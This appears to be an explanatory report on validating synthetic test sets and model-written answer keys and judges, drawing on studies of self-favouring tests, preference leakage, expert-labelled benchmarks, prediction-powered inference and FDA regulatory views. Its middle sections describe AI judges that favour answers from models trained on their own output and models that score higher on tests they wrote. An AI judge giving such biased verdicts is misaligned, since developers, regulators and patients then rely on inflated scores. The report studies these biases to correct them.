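Different models can write very different test questions from the same description of a behaviour. Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions for a test of bias. GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. A model that is even-handed on neutral questions but not on loaded ones could pass a test written by GPT-5 and fail one written by Grok 4, although both used the same definition of bias.

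The choice of model to play the user can also affect the results. In one experiment, researchers kept the scenarios fixed, varied the model playing the user, and tested a model instructed to become more and more enthusiastic. With most models as the user, the instructed model scored about six points higher than an ordinary model on the ten-point scale. With GPT-5 as the user, the difference was only one point, so a developer who used GPT-5 alone might have missed the quirk.

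A model can reliably supply answers only to questions it can solve, so the questions it writes may be too easy to distinguish between stronger models. The reading tests cited in *SHELF* illustrate this risk. A question writer can avoid this limit by starting from the answer, though few subjects allow this. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so a model can set that problem without being able to solve it.

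For many purposes, a test only has to rank models correctly. *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari et al., 2024) compared generated and real test data on six datasets covering three tasks. The generated data captured the performance of different methods well on simple tasks, such as classifying what a user wants, but less well on more complex ones, such as finding names of people and places in a text.

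Bloom and an earlier Anthropic test ranked four Claude models in the same order by how much they favoured themselves, although the scores differed. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a match by chance is unlikely. However, Gupta and colleagues had given Bloom examples modelled on the earlier test, so the two tests were not fully independent.

### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

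Suppose a model writes the answer key for a 100-question test and gets 80 answers right. If it gives the same answers when it takes the test, it scores 100%. A better model gets those 80 right and 10 of the others. Those 10 answers don't match the key, so the better model scores at most 90% and ranks below the weaker one.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured how much models gain from taking tests they wrote themselves. Seven models each wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding, and all seven took every test. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score on a test by the average score of all seven. They then subtracted the model's ratio on an established human-written test.

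On average, models had an advantage of 0.103 on their own mathematics tests and 0.058 on their own language tests. If the average score is 60%, these advantages are about 6 percentage points in mathematics and 3.5 in language. Maheshwari and colleagues had found such an advantage for smaller models but not for larger ones.

Yuan and colleagues also estimated three possible causes separately.

| Cause of the advantage | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language |
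|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions with the model's answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, reworded and answered by another model | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Human questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The causes add up to more than the total, so they overlap. Errors in the answer key mattered most in both subjects. The estimate for the choice of questions is less certain because OpenAI's o3-mini was used instead of human annotators and may have made mistakes.

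To reduce the advantage, Yuan and colleagues had several models pool their topics, reword each other's questions and compare answers before settling on an answer key. They then combined the tests, giving more weight to tests whose results agreed with the combined result. This almost eliminated the advantage, and the average correlation with scores on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833, which still leaves about 30% of the variation in scores unexplained. The method also cannot correct mistakes that most of the models share, and models often choose the same wrong answer.

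Human-written tests are an imperfect standard too. Some models did relatively badly across generated tests, and Yuan and colleagues traced this to human-written test questions in those models' training data. The generated tests may therefore have been the fairer measure of those models.

In tests of AI agents, which act by using software tools, a faulty answer key can describe actions that don't work. *SynAE* (2026) warns that generated examples may name tools that do not exist, or include a plausible output that does not carry out the instruction. Its framework uses a language model to check for these faults, unless the developer supplies fixed rules. If that model is similar to the one that generated the examples, it could miss the same faults.

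### Judges that favour students of related models

A judge can favour a model because of the data that model was trained on. For *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. These student models answered 1,305 questions from two public benchmarks, and the three original models judged which of two students had answered better.

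For each student, the researchers calculated

(W_own − W_avg) / W_avg,

where W_own is the student's win rate with its own teacher as judge, and W_avg is the average of its win rates with the two students' teachers as judges. The preference leakage score is the average of this figure for the two students. If the students are equally good overall, a score of 23.6% means that each teacher chooses its own student in about 62% of comparisons instead of 50%.

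| Teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large effects involve Gemini, so the bias may depend on how much the two teachers' preferences differ.

The judge can be a different model from the teacher. Li and colleagues varied the relationship between judge and teacher for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, using Mistral models as students.

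| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also grew with the share of synthetic data in training, with no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared. The score was only 5.2% when students first trained on human-written answers and then learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers.

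Style explains much of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified with 82% accuracy which of three students had written an answer. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Bias was smallest on mathematical questions, which have definite answers, and larger on writing and programming.

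These scores measure disagreement between judges, so they cannot show which judge is wrong. A further experiment used comparisons that people had already labelled, each including an answer from a student related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the student's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Changing the judge's instructions did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. Some of the original difference could come from qualities that raise scores from any model judge, such as length.

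Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one where people vote. Three related models are too few to show how much preference leakage distorts public rankings in general.

### Grading when there is no answer key

Model judges do especially badly when nobody can check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Because people supplied all the labels, the results depend on the models' skill at grading rather than on a model-written key.

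At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed with that researcher 68% of the time.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

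The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and the worst on about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the luckiest of 19 models with no skill could score close to 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests it had some skill.

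Models struggled partly because they used the wrong criterion. Each proposal responded to a prompt about a research problem, and the grading instructions said not to focus on how well it answered the prompt. Baig and colleagues found that models still focused on this when both proposals came from the same prompt. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs from different prompts, which implies that it matched only about 4 of the 18 pairs from the same prompt. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

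More capable models were not reliably better judges of these proposals. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The labels record researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. The test could therefore mark a model wrong for correctly disagreeing with the researchers.

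### When the human answer is wrong

In physics, experts can settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists for *TheoPhysEval*. They rewrote the questions to have numerical answers because a model judge might make mistakes when comparing formulas.

The specialists rechecked several problems that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have gotten wrong, and found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions, and its final score, with web search and other tools, was 49 out of 50. Two questions had not fully specified their conventions, so the researchers accepted any convention the models had used.

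Astra missed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The person who set it had the advantage of knowing the equation from the start, like someone who multiplies two primes and asks for the factors. The solution also depended on a loose reading of the question, so the failure may be due as much to the wording as to the model's ability.

Other physics tests have similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations and models that had nearly reached the maximum score on leading benchmarks. Errors in human-written answer keys lower the best models' scores most. Three wrong answers in a key of 50 would limit a perfect model to 94%, while a weak model would probably have missed those questions anyway.

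A strong model can help experts find errors in a human-written answer key. But if the experts recheck only the questions where the model disagrees with the key, they will miss any errors the model and the key share.

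## How to validate a synthetic test set

A score on a synthetic test set is useful only if it is close to the score the same model would get on real, correctly labelled cases. The two scores can differ because of chance, wrong labels or unrealistic cases, and each cause needs a different check.

### Where the error comes from

Suppose a classifier's accuracy is S on 5,000 generated X-rays and T on the patients it will eventually serve. Let A be its accuracy on an unlimited supply of images from the same generator, with labels from the same source. Let B be its accuracy on those images if every label were right. Then

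S − T = (S − A) + (A − B) + (B − T).

| Part | Source of the error | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| S − A | Sampling noise | A confidence interval, or a second batch from the same generator |
| A − B | Wrong labels | Experts label a random sample of the images without seeing the generator's labels |
| B − T | Mismatch between generated and real cases | A comparison with real, reliably labelled cases |

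Sampling noise is the easiest source of error to reduce, because the generator can always produce more images, but extra images do not correct wrong labels or unrealistic cases.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 85% of real patients but 95% of generated ones, because the generated patients' disease is unusually easy to see. If 11% of the generated labels are wrong at random, its score in a two-class test falls to about 85%. The synthetic score then matches the real one by coincidence, and the two might not match for another classifier.

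### A procedure

1. Define the target population. Write down which patients or documents the model will handle, which subgroups matter and how common each condition is among them. Choose the score and the largest acceptable error now, before any results can influence the choice.

2. Set aside real reference cases before training the generator. Divide the data by patient, since two scans of one person are nearly the same case. Keep the reference cases away from the classifier's training and the judge's instructions too. In the audits by Ibrahim and colleagues, the generators had trained on the patients who later served as the reference. A general-purpose language model may have read any public document, so reference documents should be unpublished or newer than its training data. At an accuracy of 85%, about 200 cases per subgroup give a margin of 5 points.

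3. Check that the generated cases have the attributes you requested. Give experts a random sample without the labels, and mix in real cases to measure how often the experts themselves are wrong. If they find no faults in 300 generated cases, the true rate of faults is probably below 1%. An automatic checker should have played no part in making or filtering the images. Then list the conditions and kinds of patient in the real reference set and look for any that the generator never produces, since inspecting generated cases cannot reveal a missing kind.

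4. Run several models on both the real and the generated cases, and compare the results by subgroup. Check whether both sets put the models and the subgroups in the same order, and also how far apart the scores are, since the order can be right when the scores are wrong. Include weak and strong models, and at least one that did not train on the generator's output.

5. Repeat the test with several generators that differ in design and, if possible, in training data. If the conclusion changes with the generator, it is not yet a conclusion about the model. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the generators may share the same gaps.

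6. Fix decision thresholds on real data. Suppose real patients with a disease get scores from 0.5 to 0.9, while clear-cut generated images of it all score above 0.7. A threshold of 0.7 would catch every generated case and miss many real ones. Use real cases from outside the reference set to choose the threshold, or the final result will look too good.

The comparison in step 4 can require more than a thousand real cases. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of 200 real patients in a subgroup and 83% of 50,000 generated ones. The difference is 3 points, but because of chance variation, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −2.5 to 8.5 points. If the hospital set a limit of 5 points, it has not shown that the generated set meets it. A difference that is not statistically significant is therefore poor evidence of agreement. If the difference stayed at 3 points, the hospital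 would need about 1,600 real patients to bring the whole range within the limit.

A hospital with data from 1,600 real patients could test a classifier on that data, so a synthetic test set is worth validating mainly if the hospital can reuse it for later classifiers.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Often the inputs are real and only the labels come from a model. A developer may have thousands of a chatbot's answers to real users, for example, but enough money for experts to grade only a few hundred. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine the two kinds of label without assuming that the model's are accurate. For an average, their estimate is

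mean judge score on many items + mean of (human score − judge score) on a few others.

The second term measures how generous or harsh the judge is, and adding it removes that bias on average. The 95% margin of error is

±1.96 √(V_d/n + V_j/N),

where n is the number of items with human labels and N the number with only the judge's. V_d is the variance of the difference between judge and human scores, and V_j is the variance of the judge's scores.

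Suppose a model judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers graded by both people and the judge, people pass 75% and the judge passes 80%, so the judge's pass rate is about 5 points too high. The corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 82 + (75 − 80) = 77%.

The judge and the people disagree on 15% of the 200 answers, or 30 of them. The judge passed 20 that people rejected and rejected 10 that people passed. This makes V_d equal to 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475, and V_j is 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.1476. The margin is

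±1.96 √(0.1475/200 + 0.1476/10,000),

or 5.4 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 75%, plus or minus 6.0 points. A developer without the judge would need about 250 human labels to reach a margin of 5.4, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts are worth about 50 more human labels. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would raise the total only to about 254, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from measuring the judge's bias on 200 answers.

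Treating all the judge's verdicts as correct would give 82%, plus or minus 0.8 points. The margin is that narrow only because it excludes the judge's mistakes.

If the judge is poor enough, the correction gives a wider margin than the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies every judge score in the formula by a weight, λ. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The estimate is still right on average for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. The table uses the pass rates from the example and varies how often the judge and the people disagree. Brackets show the number of human labels that would give the same margin.

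| Disagreement | Original method | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±3.1 points (740 labels) | ±3.1 points (760) |
| 15% | ±5.4 points (250) | ±4.9 points (300) |
| 25% | ±6.9 points (150) | ±5.8 points (220) |

A better judge therefore helps far more than additional verdicts from the same one.

### When the correction fails

The basic method requires the small and large sets to be random samples from the same population. If people label only the answers that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong for the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the two populations differ.

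The judge must also be independent of the items that people labelled. If a developer rewrote the judge's instructions until it did well on those 200 answers, it would seem more accurate than it is on the other 10,000. The method treats the human labels as the truth, so it cannot correct the experts' errors.

Each model under test needs its own correction. A judge that overrates models trained on its own output might score one model 10 points too high and another accurately, and applying the average correction to both would leave the first with an unfair lead. Subgroups also need their own corrections, since a judge may score answers too low in one language but not in another. If two models' scores each have a margin of error of 5.4 points from separate samples, the margin for the difference between them is about 7.6 points.

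The method's main limitation is that it corrects generated labels on real inputs from the target population but cannot show that generated inputs represent that population. Suppose the 10,200 questions in the example had come from a generator that writes unusually easy ones. People's labels would still correct the judge's mistakes, and 77% would be a fair estimate of performance on generated questions. But if the chatbot answered only 65% of real users' questions acceptably, the estimate would be 12 points too high, and the calculation would not reveal the error. In terms of the error split, the method corrects A − B but leaves B − T unchanged.

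### Newer estimators

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 refine these methods or try to extend them to generated inputs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare prediction-powered inference with an older approach from the study of measurement error. The older approach uses the human labels to estimate how often the judge passes a good answer, s, and how often it rejects a bad one, c. If the judge passes a share q of the large set, the corrected estimate is

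(q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

In the example, the judge passed 140 of the 150 answers that people accepted and rejected 30 of the 50 that they did not. The formula gives 79%, with a margin of about 8 points. This margin is wider than for human labels alone because the estimate of c depends on only 50 answers. But the approach has an advantage when the small and large sets contain different shares of good answers, because it requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in both.

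*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) helps researchers plan how many human labels to collect, and its case studies include skin images. The developer in the example would need about 670 human labels with the judge, or 800 without it, to bring the margin down to 3 points.

Kulynych and colleagues point out that such methods cover only some estimates, including averages, quantiles and the results of certain regressions. The Matthews correlation coefficient from the chest CT audit, for example, is not an average over patients, so the formula for averages does not apply. They add that a valid method does not guarantee a more accurate estimate, because accuracy also depends on the quality of the synthetic data.

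*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator that combines real cases with fully synthetic ones, whose inputs are also generated. The synthetic cases improve precision when deviations in the synthetic data predict deviations in the real data, and otherwise add little or nothing. The statistical guarantees hold for large samples, so with very few real cases the confidence intervals may miss the true value more often than they should. This risk is greatest in audits of the smallest groups, which have the fewest real cases.

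*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) starts from the fact that researchers can't draw conclusions about real cases from generated samples without an assumption that connects the two. Its method estimates the connection from earlier tasks that have both real and synthetic results. Suppose a hospital has accurately measured the gap between real and generated scores for 19 groups of patients, and the largest gap was 8 points. If a twentieth group is exchangeable with these, meaning that any of the 20 was equally likely to have the largest gap, there is a 5% chance that its gap exceeds 8 points. This holds even if the generator is poor, because the measured gaps would be larger too.

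Unlike the 19 groups, the new group presumably has too few real patients to measure its gap. A generator has probably learned less about a rare group, so its gap may well be larger. The paper offers extensions that relax strict exchangeability, but a hospital would still have to justify some link between common groups and rare ones.

### What medical regulators say

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes synthetic data as a possible supplement to patient data, and its research page, *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI*, sets out a programme to study the possibilities and limitations of this use. The agency defines synthetic data broadly, including simulations of patients' bodies and of scanners as well as the output of trained models. One of its tools provides simulated mammograms for comparing AI systems. Researchers know the correct label when they place a tumour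 in a simulated breast themselves, but the breast may still differ from a real one, so comparison with real cases is still necessary.

Speaking of AI devices in general, Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, told a conference in 2026 that developers should validate AI in the population they intend it for, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime in January 2025, and the final version is on an FDA agenda of documents it plans to issue. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, October 2026) covers the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

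The most detailed recent ideas concern devices that use generative AI, such as a chatbot that advises patients. In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no requirements for evidence. The agency is considering testing the finished device on benchmarks, followed by what it calls clinical confirmation. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), confirmation could range from a test on past patients' real inputs to a prospective clinical study. Independent organisations might maintain the test datasets, which would help keep them separate from developers' generators.

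Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that synthetic cases could supplement real inputs where data is scarce. The paper also proposes that experts who judge a device's answers be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model, and that the same rule apply to a language model used as a judge. A company whose device runs on an OpenAI model could then presumably not use another OpenAI model as the judge.

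Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, has argued for model judges since 2024. It suggests that experts label 1,000 of 10,000 reports and that a model trained on those labels judge the other 9,000. The saving depends on how good the judge is. With the pass rates and 15% disagreement from the earlier example, the 1,000 human labels and 9,000 model verdicts are equivalent to about 1,140 human labels. With 5% disagreement, they are equivalent to about 2,900. Measuring the judge's errors would also require more human labels, because the judge was trained on the first 1,000.

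Like the procedure above, the discussion paper would also have companies specify the scope of testing, the scoring rules and the passing criteria in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). But Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper does not explain how a company should choose those criteria for a device whose output varies. The FDA has asked for advice on how many cases a test needs.
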